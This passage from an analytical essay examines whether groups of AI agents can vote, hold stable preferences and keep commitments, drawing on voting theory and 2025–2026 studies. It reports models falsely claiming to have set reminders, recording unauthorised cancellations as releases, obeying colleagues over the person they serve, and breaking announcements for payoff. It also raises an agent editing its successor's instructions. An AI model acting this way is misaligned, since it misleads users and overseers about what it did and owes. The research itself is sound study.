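The Village is closer to fieldwork than to a controlled experiment, so we can't tell from it how much of this comes from the memory system and how much from the models, which may improve. A small pilot experiment compared agents with and without memory. Three agents based on the same Claude model took the roles of proposer, critic and synthesiser and discussed a series of claims, for about 50 rounds with memory and 48 without. The differences between the agents' vocabularies tended to grow over time with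 memory (a rank correlation of 0.51), but there was no significant trend without it (0.12). The average difference was almost the same in both conditions, at about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is weak evidence because there was only one run of each kind, and the measurements came from overlapping sets of rounds, which makes the trend look more certain than it is. The assigned roles may also explain much of the difference between the agents. If the effect is real, memory could gradually make copies of one model less alike, which would strengthen the case for counting them as separate members. But the pilot measured only the agents' choice of words, so it doesn't show whether they kept to anything they had decided.

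## Whether the members need stable preferences

A day-two instance can learn from good notes what the group decided, but it may not want the same thing. If someone asked the five computing agents again whether to cap each of them at 20 units, one of the three that said yes might now say no. Voting rules require surprisingly little of voters, so a vote can still be worth something even if the voters' preferences change when a question is repeated or reworded, or when different agents are present.

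### What goes into a voting rule

A group can vote without its members having stable preferences. An aggregation rule turns one set of ballots, cast at one time, into one result. Each ballot is a yes or no or, when there are several options, often a ranking from best to worst. The result depends only on the ballots, so it would be the same if a voter had arrived at the same ranking by tossing coins.

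Stable preferences would not guarantee a stable group ranking either. Suppose three agents have to decide which job gets some spare computing time, and their preferences never change.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Backup | Index | Report |
| Agent B | Index | Report | Backup |
| Agent C | Report | Backup | Index |

A and C prefer the backup to the index, A and B prefer the index to the report, and B and C prefer the report to the backup. Each job loses to another by 2–1, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. This is the counterpart of the discursive dilemma for rankings. If the agents vote on two jobs and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

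The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other rules have similar trouble. If there are at least two voters and three options, no rule for turning their rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of rankings that the voters might have.
- It always ranks all the options, without cycles.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
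- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences become the group's whatever the others think.

The theorem is less damaging to binding decisions than it may sound. If each of the three agents picked one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle. The size of the cap is also easier to settle than the choice of job, because caps run from low to high. If each agent likes a cap less the further it is from the agent's favourite, the median favourite beats every other cap in a majority vote. A group also needs only one outcome to bind itself, not a complete ranking. The three agents could agree beforehand on an order of voting and accept the last winner, which could bind them even though it would depend on the order.

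### How often a repeat vote would go the other way

Suppose each of the five computing agents has a 0.1 chance of reversing its vote when someone asks again, independently of the others. The 3–2 result for the cap reverses if more of the three yes voters switch than of the two no voters. The chance of this is

0.81 × 0.271 + 0.18 × 0.028 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.22

In each product, the first number is the chance that none, one or both of the no voters switch, and the second is the chance that more yes voters than that switch. A 5–0 result is much less likely to be reversed, because at least three agents would have to switch.

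| Original result | Chance of reversal if agents switch independently | Chance of reversal if all five switch together |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | About 1% | 10% |
| 4–1 | About 5% | 10% |
| 3–2 | About 22% | 10% |

The right-hand column covers an extreme case in which one cause, such as a new wording, affects all five agents alike. A large majority then offers no more protection than a narrow one. This could be a problem for agents that run on the same model.

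The recorded vote is still final, even though a repeat vote would have a 22% chance of reversing it. Similarly, an election recount checks whether officials counted the ballots correctly, not whether the voters still agree with them. If the agents' rule is that a majority vote settles the cap for a week, later changes of mind have no effect until somebody calls a vote to repeal it. Without such a rule, the agents might vote afresh on each of the six remaining days. If each agent had the same 0.1 chance of departing from its original vote each time, the chance that at least one ballot would reject the cap would be about 78%.

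The vote is weaker as evidence of what the members want. An outvoted agent might reasonably ask why a majority that could easily change should decide how much computing time it gets. The best answer is probably that the agent accepted the procedure. An owner who relies on the vote to learn which policy would suit the agents' jobs has a stronger objection than the outvoted agent. Asking each agent three times and counting its most common answer would cut the chance of reversal from 22% to about 8%, but only if the reversals are random.

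### People's preferences are unstable too

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on such questions and answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen later argued that vague survey questions explained much of the instability. Whatever the cause, if five voters each had an independent 7 in 20 chance of reversing their answer, a 3–2 result would flip 44% of the time.

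People can also contradict themselves predictably. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Results like these led many psychologists to think that people often construct a preference while answering a question, rather than recalling one they already have.

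Elections and contracts bind people even when their preferences change, so human institutions can't depend on everyone having stable preferences. Institutions partly supply the stability themselves, for instance through fixed terms of office and rules that make laws hard to repeal. The computing agents could do the same by requiring four votes out of five to repeal the cap, which would reduce the chance that a repeat of the 3–2 ballot would overturn it from 22% to about 2%.

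The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle used the term "structure-induced equilibrium" for outcomes that an institution's rules keep stable even though majority preferences alone might cycle. William Riker objected that people who keep losing under a set of rules will try to change them, so the choice of rules becomes unstable instead. This objection has less force for AI agents that can't change the rules their builder has set, but then much of the stability comes from the builder rather than the group.

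Somebody still has to treat the procedure as settling the matter. In Bratman's theory of institutions, a kernel of members does this, and in Hart's theory of law, officials do. They need a steady policy about votes, but their views about computing time can change.

### How stable are the preferences of language models?

A model may give different answers to the same question, or it may answer consistently until the wording or setting changes. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) separates these cases by repeating some questions after three to four weeks. In a vote, repeating the ballot can average out random changes but not the effect of a slanted question.

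The assumed reversal rate of 0.1 is realistic for some models. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) includes a test named AITA, after a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the models were accessed through the developer's API, test–retest reliability was 89.8% for GPT 5.3 Instant and 95.6% for the thinking version of GPT 5.4. At the second model's reversal rate of 4.4%, a 3–2 result would reverse about 12% of the time.

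An average can hide where the reversals happen. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) put each question to each model 33 times, 12 of them with the options in the opposite order. In 82.7% of cases, the model gave the same answer every time. If each answer had a one-in-ten chance of departing from the usual one, all 33 would match only about 3% of the time. So the models seem to answer most questions consistently and waver on a minority. If they waver mainly where the options look about equally good, close votes will be less reliable than the average suggests.

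#### Coherent rankings and forced choices

The best-known evidence that models have a ranking behind their answers comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made the models choose. They then assumed that the value a model places on outcome *x* varies around an average *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*), so that the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

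*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ[(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives 50% if the averages are equal, and about 90% if they differ by 1.28 times the square root. It fitted the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

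That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the answers reflect no ranking. But forcing a model to choose may exaggerate its preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale had a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

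This matters for ballot design, because five agents might split 3–2 on a form that offers only "yes" and "no", but all abstain if the form lets them. It doesn't prove that the ranking was an illusion, since someone who considers two candidates equally good may still lean towards one when pressed.

Khan and colleagues also tested five models on survey questions. Listing the answers in reverse order, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the results by more than a typical difference between countries. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports a similar problem with moral questions. GPT-4o rarely chose an action that reflected the value of sanctity when it had six options, but agreed with such actions fairly often when it considered them one at a time. A group that picks one proposal from a list could therefore reach a different result from a group that votes on each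 proposal separately.

Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a test from economics that allows some inconsistency. In each of 161 rounds, 39 models each chose one of 100 combinations of answers to five moral questions, such as one on lying to spare someone's feelings. The combinations on offer changed every round, so a model often couldn't pick its ideal one. Seror checked whether each model's choices could all come from one ranking and compared the result with random choices from the same sets. Seven models passed, meaning they were more consistent than 95% of the random data. About two would pass by luck, so some of the consistency is real, but most models failed. One that passed was a very small version of Llama 3.2, which suggests that this kind of consistency doesn't simply come with greater ability.

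#### The 2026 retests

In late 2025, Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* cited the studies by Mazeika and Khan and concluded that there was too little evidence to treat AI agents like the people in economic models. Newer experiments suggest that both studies were partly right.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between 50 outcomes in five settings: with no task, or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were very similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied between settings, by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of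 seven world regions when working on a school essay, but in none when working on a news article.

Rewording had much less effect than changing the setting. In a related test of how one model compared countries, paraphrases produced significant changes in 10% of comparisons between versions, compared with 37% for different settings. This is a problem for the computing agents because an instance that now has a 35-unit job may vote differently from its predecessor, even if both would answer consistently in the same setting.

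Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that nine openly available models gave fairly steady preferences about flights, restaurants and products when the wording and the order of the options changed. But the models disagreed a good deal with one another, so replacing the model behind an agent might change its vote more than rewording the question would.

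In most of these studies, models chose between outcomes that they would never face. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier warned that a radically unstable agent could not act rationally. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). However, several models tended to pick the option in a particular position. Without the worst of these models, the trend for questions was somewhat weaker, and there was no significant trend for choices between job tasks. A group could reduce this position bias by giving each voter the options in a random order.

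A steady ranking may not motivate an agent either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven models whose rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. AI judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. They preferred work done after an added plea to do well 76.8% of the time. So even an agent that always votes for the cap might not work harder to keep it, and an instruction to respect the vote could have more effect than the agent's own preference.

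Some inconsistency remains even in recent tests. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons between answers to reframed moral scenarios, although they tested three fairly small models. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that six models gave conflicting valuations of flights, apartments and hotels depending on the type of question, as people did with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets.

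*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests a possible explanation, which is that a model's choices may reflect several rankings rather than one. If a single agent picked one of the three rankings in the spare-time example at random each time it compared two jobs, it would choose the backup over the index, the index over the report, and the report over the backup, each two times in three. The agent's own choices would then tend to form a cycle, as the votes of a group can.

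Hadfield and Koh suggest that an AI agent might deliberately change its preferences so that its future self would serve its present goals better. An agent that wanted the cap to last could, if it had permission, edit its successor's instructions so that the successor wanted this too. The successor would then keep the cap without being bound to it.

### What company does to preferences

The voters described so far answered alone. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent reads other agents' answers first. One agent answered questions with a known correct answer after seeing the views of five others. The researchers had told some of those five to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply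 when there were three. With five, Gemma3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%. Longer arguments for the wrong answer also lowered accuracy more.

It is sensible for agents to defer to one another somewhat, since five independent opinions can be good evidence, but deference can make a vote a poor measure of what each agent thinks separately. If five agents vote one at a time and can see earlier ballots, three early yes votes may lead the other two to vote yes when they would have voted no. The result is 5–0, which looks far more secure than 3–2 although the agents' separate views are the same. Having every agent vote before seeing the others' ballots would avoid this.

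Agents may follow a majority even without arguments. In a study that *Science Advances* published in 2026, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two arbitrary options. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. As Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. The chance that an agent chose a given option was roughly

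*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where *m* is the share of agents with that option minus the share with the other, and *β* is what the researchers call the majority force. If 60% of agents have the option, *m* is 0.2. With *β* at 1, the next agent chooses it about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With *β* at 3.75, the next agent chooses it about 82% of the time, and the majority can snowball until everyone agrees.

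For most models, the majority force weakened in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that consensus became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tested. These are old models, so the trend towards consensus in larger groups is more informative than the exact limits. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the limits reflect how well an agent can detect a slight majority in a long list. If so, showing agents a running total might let larger groups agree.

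A group of agents may settle on a choice that goes against its members' prior leanings. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't, and each remembers only its last five encounters. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory.

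Interaction could strengthen an agent's initial preference, create one where there had been none, or reverse it. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o agents had no clear initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. The choice of word had no practical consequences, so these results may not carry over to disputes about resources. They do show that testing agents individually can give the wrong idea of what a group will choose, and that a result for five agents may not hold for 50.

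### Why convergence is not yet a decision

The 1,000 agents that chose the same option in the majority-following experiment had only converged, like five computing agents that all happen to use 20 units without a vote. They had no proposal before them, had not agreed that a majority would decide, and did not settle the question by a vote. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

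Agreement doesn't become a binding decision by lasting a long time, either. Dolan also describes *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a follow-up in which a few stubborn agents pushed a population towards a view its members would otherwise have tended to reject. The population kept that view after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. Each remaining agent conformed because the others did, which can keep a result in place indefinitely. But none had a duty to conform, or standing to complain if another stopped.

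The 3–2 vote for the cap is almost the reverse. Two agents still disagree, and a repeat ballot might well go the other way. But if all five accepted the voting rule, the vote produced a decision that the dissenters can break or try to repeal.

Convergence could become a decision if the agents agreed beforehand to treat it as one. In the word game, Flint and colleagues counted a group as having reached consensus when 98% of its recent encounters produced a match, but the agents knew nothing about this threshold. If they had agreed at the start that reaching it would fix the word for everyone, the same series of choices would have worked as a vote.

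## Whether AI agents can make and keep commitments

If the five computing agents agree to treat a majority vote as final and then adopt the 20-unit cap, each has made a commitment about the coming week. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether language models can make and keep promises. These experiments build on an account of commitment that computer scientists developed for much simpler software agents.

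### What one agent owes another

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment as a relation with four parts:

*c* = C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*)

As in the definition Tang and colleagues use, *x* is the debtor and *y* is the creditor. Here *p* is what the debtor must make true, such as staying within 20 units a day this week. Singh also includes *G*, the group whose rules govern the commitment and settle disputes about it. For the cap, *G* is all five agents.

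Singh lists six things that can happen to a commitment. The examples apply them to the cap.

| Operation | Who performs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Usually the debtor, often by taking on a role | An agent joins the group and accepts its voting rule |
| Discharge | The debtor, by making *p* true | The week ends and the agent has never gone over 20 units |
| Cancel | The debtor, as far as the group's rules allow | The instance with the 35-unit job backs out |
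| Release | The creditor or the group | A majority votes to repeal the cap |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | A day-two instance takes over the commitment of a day-one voter |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | An agent passes its claim to a newcomer that takes over its share |

A later version, in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, adds a condition that has to hold before the debtor must act. The debtor can cancel the commitment without violating it only before the condition holds. For example, if the condition is the start of a new day, an instance that backs out at noon that day has broken its commitment.

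Delegation could help with the overnight restart. An agent that votes on day one can't directly commit the instance that replaces it, but on Singh's account the group can make the new instance the debtor. An agent can also acquire commitments by adopting a role that carries them, so the group could attach the cap to each share of computing time, as the law attached debts to land in Jefferson's example. On Singh's account, a named group can also keep its identity while its members change, so the group itself survives the restart.

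A lot therefore depends on who wrote the rules. Singh remarked that in most working multi-agent systems of the 1990s, agents received their roles automatically and could not leave them, like members of a caste. Many groups of AI agents still work this way.

According to Singh, whether a debtor has kept a commitment depends on what happens in the world, not on what the debtor was thinking. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) explains that anyone who has seen the messages can check a commitment to act, whereas checking a commitment merely to intend to act would require looking inside the sender. Treating promises as commitments to act also seems more practical for AI agents, since it is hard to read intentions from a language model's weights.

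The definition determines when an agent has a commitment, but the agent may still fail to keep it. To keep commitments reliably, an agent must be able to act when required, keep track of what it has committed to, recognise who can release it, and follow through even when it would gain by breaking a commitment.

### Promises an agent cannot carry out

In his 1969 work on speech acts, John Searle treated the ability to perform an act as a condition for promising it. Someone who promises to feed a friend's cat tomorrow, but is flying abroad tonight, has made a defective promise. The promise will not get the cat fed, though the friend can still complain and may be owed an apology or a replacement cat-sitter.

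Tang and colleagues tested how often language models make promises of this kind. They gave four openly available models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." When the models had no tools and no information about their set-up, they promised something they could not do in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in another 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%.

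These rates depend on the requests. The models failed in 82% of responses to requests to remember something for next time, and in about 19% of responses to requests to monitor something. The researchers wrote over half of the requests from templates, and the models failed less often (26.2%) on requests that came from real voice-assistant commands. The automatic checker was also somewhat too strict, but correcting for its false alarms would still leave a failure rate of at least 31.5%.

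GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in only 4.4% of responses, although it was also the judge in this experiment. It usually told the user it could not do what they asked.

Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies on the smaller models. Without any remedy, the failure rate was 45.9% with no tools and 14.8% with a scheduler. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with a scheduler | Change in wrongly refused requests, with a scheduler |
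|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what its set-up can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to use the right tool or admit that it can't help | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite the bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting replies worked best, but it did so by removing promises. A rewritten reply no longer includes "I'll remind you at 9 am", and the user still has no reminder. This is clearly better for users, who at least know not to expect one. It is less useful for a group that wants to make binding decisions, because the group needs members that can take on commitments as well as honestly decline them. Adding a scheduler did more to help models take on commitments. With one available, the smaller models set up what the user wanted in 54.8% of responses.

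The cap differs from a reminder because it requires agents *not* to do something. A day-one instance that promises not to exceed 20 units tomorrow will keep its promise automatically, since it won't exist tomorrow. Its promise that its successor will stay within the cap is empty unless it can affect what the successor does, for example through a note that software loads every morning or a permission setting that it can change.

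### Keeping track of promises, and knowing who can cancel them

An agent that can carry out a promise may still forget it, or may drop it because the wrong person told it to. Lan Wei and colleagues studied both problems in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* In one of their simulated workplace chats, Alice asks an AI assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it promises to do so. Later, Alice, a colleague she has put in charge, another colleague, her manager or a bot tries to cancel the booking. Only Alice and the colleague she put in charge have the authority to cancel, unless the operator's policy gives it to someone else.

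The full experiment had 1,440 episodes, which varied in who cancelled and how, what the promise was, how long the assistant had to remember it, and whether a written policy explained who could cancel. The researchers used a quarter of the episodes to tune the set-up and reported results for the other 1,080.

Smaller and larger models tended to make opposite mistakes. Without a policy, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room a few messages later. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model from the same family, never did this. But it dropped the promise in 89% of runs in which an ordinary colleague told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. When nobody had cancelled the promise, the larger Qwen model still dropped it in 31% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%, but these rates are far too low to explain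 how often they dropped it when a colleague told them to.

So the smaller model lost track of its promises, while the larger ones kept track but took instructions from the wrong people. The remedies fit this explanation. A one-paragraph policy on who could cancel a promise made the larger models check with Alice much more often, but did little to stop the smaller Qwen model from carrying out cancelled promises. To address that problem, Wei and colleagues gave the models a ledger for recording each promise, whom they owed it to and any change in its status. The table shows the percentage of episodes each model handled correctly.

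| Model | No help | Policy only | Ledger only | Policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 35 | 27 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 44 | 33 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36 | 59 | 35 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 63 | 39 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29 | 49 | 43 | 83 |

The ledger alone hardly helped most models because they made false entries in it. When someone without standing tried to cancel a promise, these models recorded it as released in 42% to 85% of runs and then acted on that entry. Combining the ledger with the policy worked better than the policy alone for all five models, but the improvement clearly exceeded the statistical uncertainty only for GPT-6 Luna. This test excluded GPT-6.1 Sol because it never carried out a cancelled promise. The policy alone raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 50% to 81%.

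A record can also mislead an agent if it doesn't show that a commitment has been cancelled. In another test, the researchers themselves supplied a record saying that the assistant owed Alice the booking, and they left it unchanged when she cancelled. Gemma carried out cancelled promises in 74% of runs with this record, compared with 53% without it. A note that reads "maximum 20 units" could mislead a computing agent in the same way after the group has repealed the cap. Some designers already include a commitment's status in the record. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes records that follow a delegated task from the first request until its completion or refusal.

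Each promise in the experiment was owed to one party, whereas the commitment to the cap is owed to several. Suppose one of the other agents tells the instance with the 35-unit job that it doesn't mind if the instance goes over. That agent may be able to waive its own complaint, but it can't waive the others', and on Gilbert's theory of joint commitment it can't release anyone alone. The larger models readily accepted a colleague's word, which suggests that they might exceed the cap anyway.

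A false report of a repeal vote could be just as effective. When a colleague said that Alice had cancelled, GPT-6.1 Sol checked with her in 44% of runs without the policy and in all runs with it. Without the policy, four of the six models checked in at most 10% of runs. The computing agents would therefore probably benefit from a rule that only a recorded majority vote can lift the cap, and that an agent must look up the vote before relying on it.

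### Breaking promises when it pays

The assistant in the workplace chats had nothing to gain by breaking its word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in games where doing so was often advantageous. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. On average, models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

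This sounds worse than it is. The models had not chosen the announcements, which the researchers assigned to them. They faced no penalty for departing from them, and the instructions told them to "maximize your final payout". The researchers also went through every possible combination of announcements, including some that it would be silly to honour. In one game, for example, each player picks an effort level from 0 to 5 and receives

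3 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 2 × (own effort)

Suppose a model has announced 5 and everyone else has announced 0. If it keeps its word, it loses 10 and helps nobody, since the lowest effort is 0 either way. It can avoid the loss by switching to 0. The study counts this switch as a broken promise, although a sensible person would probably do the same and the others would hardly object.

Other cases look more like cheating. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person eating it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each person comes out $3 ahead. If one person switches to the expensive dish, that person comes out $6.80 ahead and each of the others only $1.80.

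In the study, models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group overall, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. The instance with the 35-unit job is in the second situation, because its gain would leave the other agents with less computing time.

Shi and colleagues also had another model read the reasoning behind more than 20,000 broken announcements. It found that most of the models seldom acknowledged that they were breaking a promise, which fits the idea that they were simply looking for the best payoff. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model might have noticed the conflict without mentioning it.

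### Planned deviations in repeated games

In a later study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. From the plans, the researchers could tell whether an agent already planned to break its word when it made the announcement.

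In the games where agents broke their word most often, their private plans had already described doing so in more than 90% of cases. But when GPT-5.2 broke its word in a game where somebody has to volunteer for an unpleasant job, it had planned to do so only 4.5% of the time. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The researchers also warn that a written plan may not reflect what goes on inside a model.

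The same model could keep most of its announcements in one game and break most of them in another. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in the effort game but 61.9% of them in the volunteering game. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in the effort game and 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma. In the effort game, honest announcements help everyone, because nobody wants to work harder than the laziest player. A low rate of broken announcements in that game therefore doesn't show that a model treats its announcements as binding.

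Some agents became more honest with experience. In groups made up entirely of Claude models, every agent broke its word in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% did so in the second. Greater honesty did not always lead to cooperation, however. When one Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them at first announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced the expensive one. They trusted one another more by then, but each still earned $2 a round when they could have earned $3.

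Mixed groups had another problem, because models treated announcements differently. Llama 4 Maverick tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, as if their announcements were commitments. Claude and GPT-5.2 did not. A single Llama agent that announced first in a group with four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned $2.62 each. The gap appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten, and the Llama agent did slightly worse when it announced last. The gaps were much smaller in most of the other games, where cooperating doesn't give money so directly to agents that don't cooperate.

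People who design multi-agent systems don't agree on what a promise means either. For Singh, a promise normally creates an obligation. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) uses Promise Theory, in which a promise is a one-sided statement of intent that obliges nobody. If two of the five computing agents understood their votes in Singh's sense and the other three in the Promise Theory sense, the two would keep to the cap but the three might ignore it. The group could reduce this risk by stating in every agent's instructions what a vote commits it to.

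### How well people keep promises

People also break promises when it pays, though less often than one might expect if they cared only about money. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired students to play a game once without ever learning each other's identity. One student decided whether to trust the other, who could send a written message before the game. A trusted student could keep $14 and leave the partner with nothing, or cooperate by accepting $10 and giving the partner a five-in-six chance of $12. Of those who promised in their message to cooperate, 79% did, compared with 33% of those who made no promise.

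More cooperative people may simply be more likely to make promises, which could explain part of the difference. But Charness and Dufwenberg think that promises also work through guilt. Let *τ* be how confident a student thinks the partner is that the student will cooperate, and let *γ* be how sensitive the student is to guilt. Their model treats keeping the $14 as worth

14 − 10*γτ*

so the student cooperates if this is less than 10, which means that *γτ* is greater than 0.4. If the partner seems 50% confident, only students with *γ* above 0.8 will cooperate. If a promise raises the partner's apparent confidence to 80%, a *γ* above 0.5 is enough.

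Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found that other people's expectations can't fully explain promise-keeping. Pairs of students in Jena exchanged messages, and Vanberg then gave half of the decision-makers a new partner before they played a similar game. The new partner had often received a promise from someone else and didn't know about the switch. Decision-makers could read the new partner's earlier messages, so they knew what that partner expected.

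| Decision-maker's situation | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| Had promised to cooperate and kept the same partner | 73% |
| Had made a promise, but now faced someone with another person's promise | 54% |
| Had made a promise, but now faced someone who had received none | 52% |
| Had made no promise and kept the same partner | 52% |

People kept their own promises to the person they had made them to, but another person's promise had almost no effect on what they did. If the computing agents' successors behave like people and see the day-one vote as somebody else's, even a complete record of the vote might change very little about what they do.

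Some evidence suggests that models may differ from people. In the workplace chats, the researchers inserted a promise they had written for the assistant, and GPT-6.1 Sol still carried it out in 83% of runs in which nobody tried to cancel it. A model may treat any promise attributed to it in its context as its own, which would make inheriting commitments easier for models than for people. But no one in those chats offered the model a reward for dropping the promise, so a version of Vanberg's experiment with successive instances of a model would be more informative.

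### Incapacity, poor design or ordinary strategy

Models broke 56.6% of their announcements, while students in the two human experiments broke 21% to 27% of their promises. These rates are hard to compare because the students had chosen to make their promises and nobody had told them to maximise their payouts. The human experiments also included people who made no promise, which gives some idea of how much promising changed behaviour. The 56.6% figure has no such baseline, so it doesn't show whether the announcements affected what the models did.

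People also break their word freely when the setting allows it. Charness and Dufwenberg mention poker, where bluffing causes no guilt because nobody expects players to tell the truth. A model told to "maximize your final payout" may reasonably treat the game as something like poker. Breaking its word there doesn't show that it couldn't keep a promise in a setting where others relied on it.

The failures have different causes, which are partly evident from what fixes them. Most empty promises come from poor design, since they become rarer when developers add the missing tool or when the model is good enough to notice that it lacks one. Dropping a promise when the wrong person says to also looks like a design problem, because a paragraph of policy largely fixes it in the larger models. Carrying out cancelled promises is closer to a limit on what small models can do, although a ledger makes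 up for much of it. The broken announcements look mostly like ordinary strategic behaviour by agents told to win.

However, the cap does not bind an agent that keeps its word only when doing so serves its goal. The instance with the 35-unit job has to stop at 20 units even though its job gives it a reason to continue. The experiments suggest that a recorded promise may not stop it if its instructions tell it only to finish the job as fast as possible. Its developers could instruct it to respect votes even when this conflicts with its job, or the agents could back their promises with something stronger, such as contracts that change their incentives. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lets agents negotiate such contracts before they start to play.

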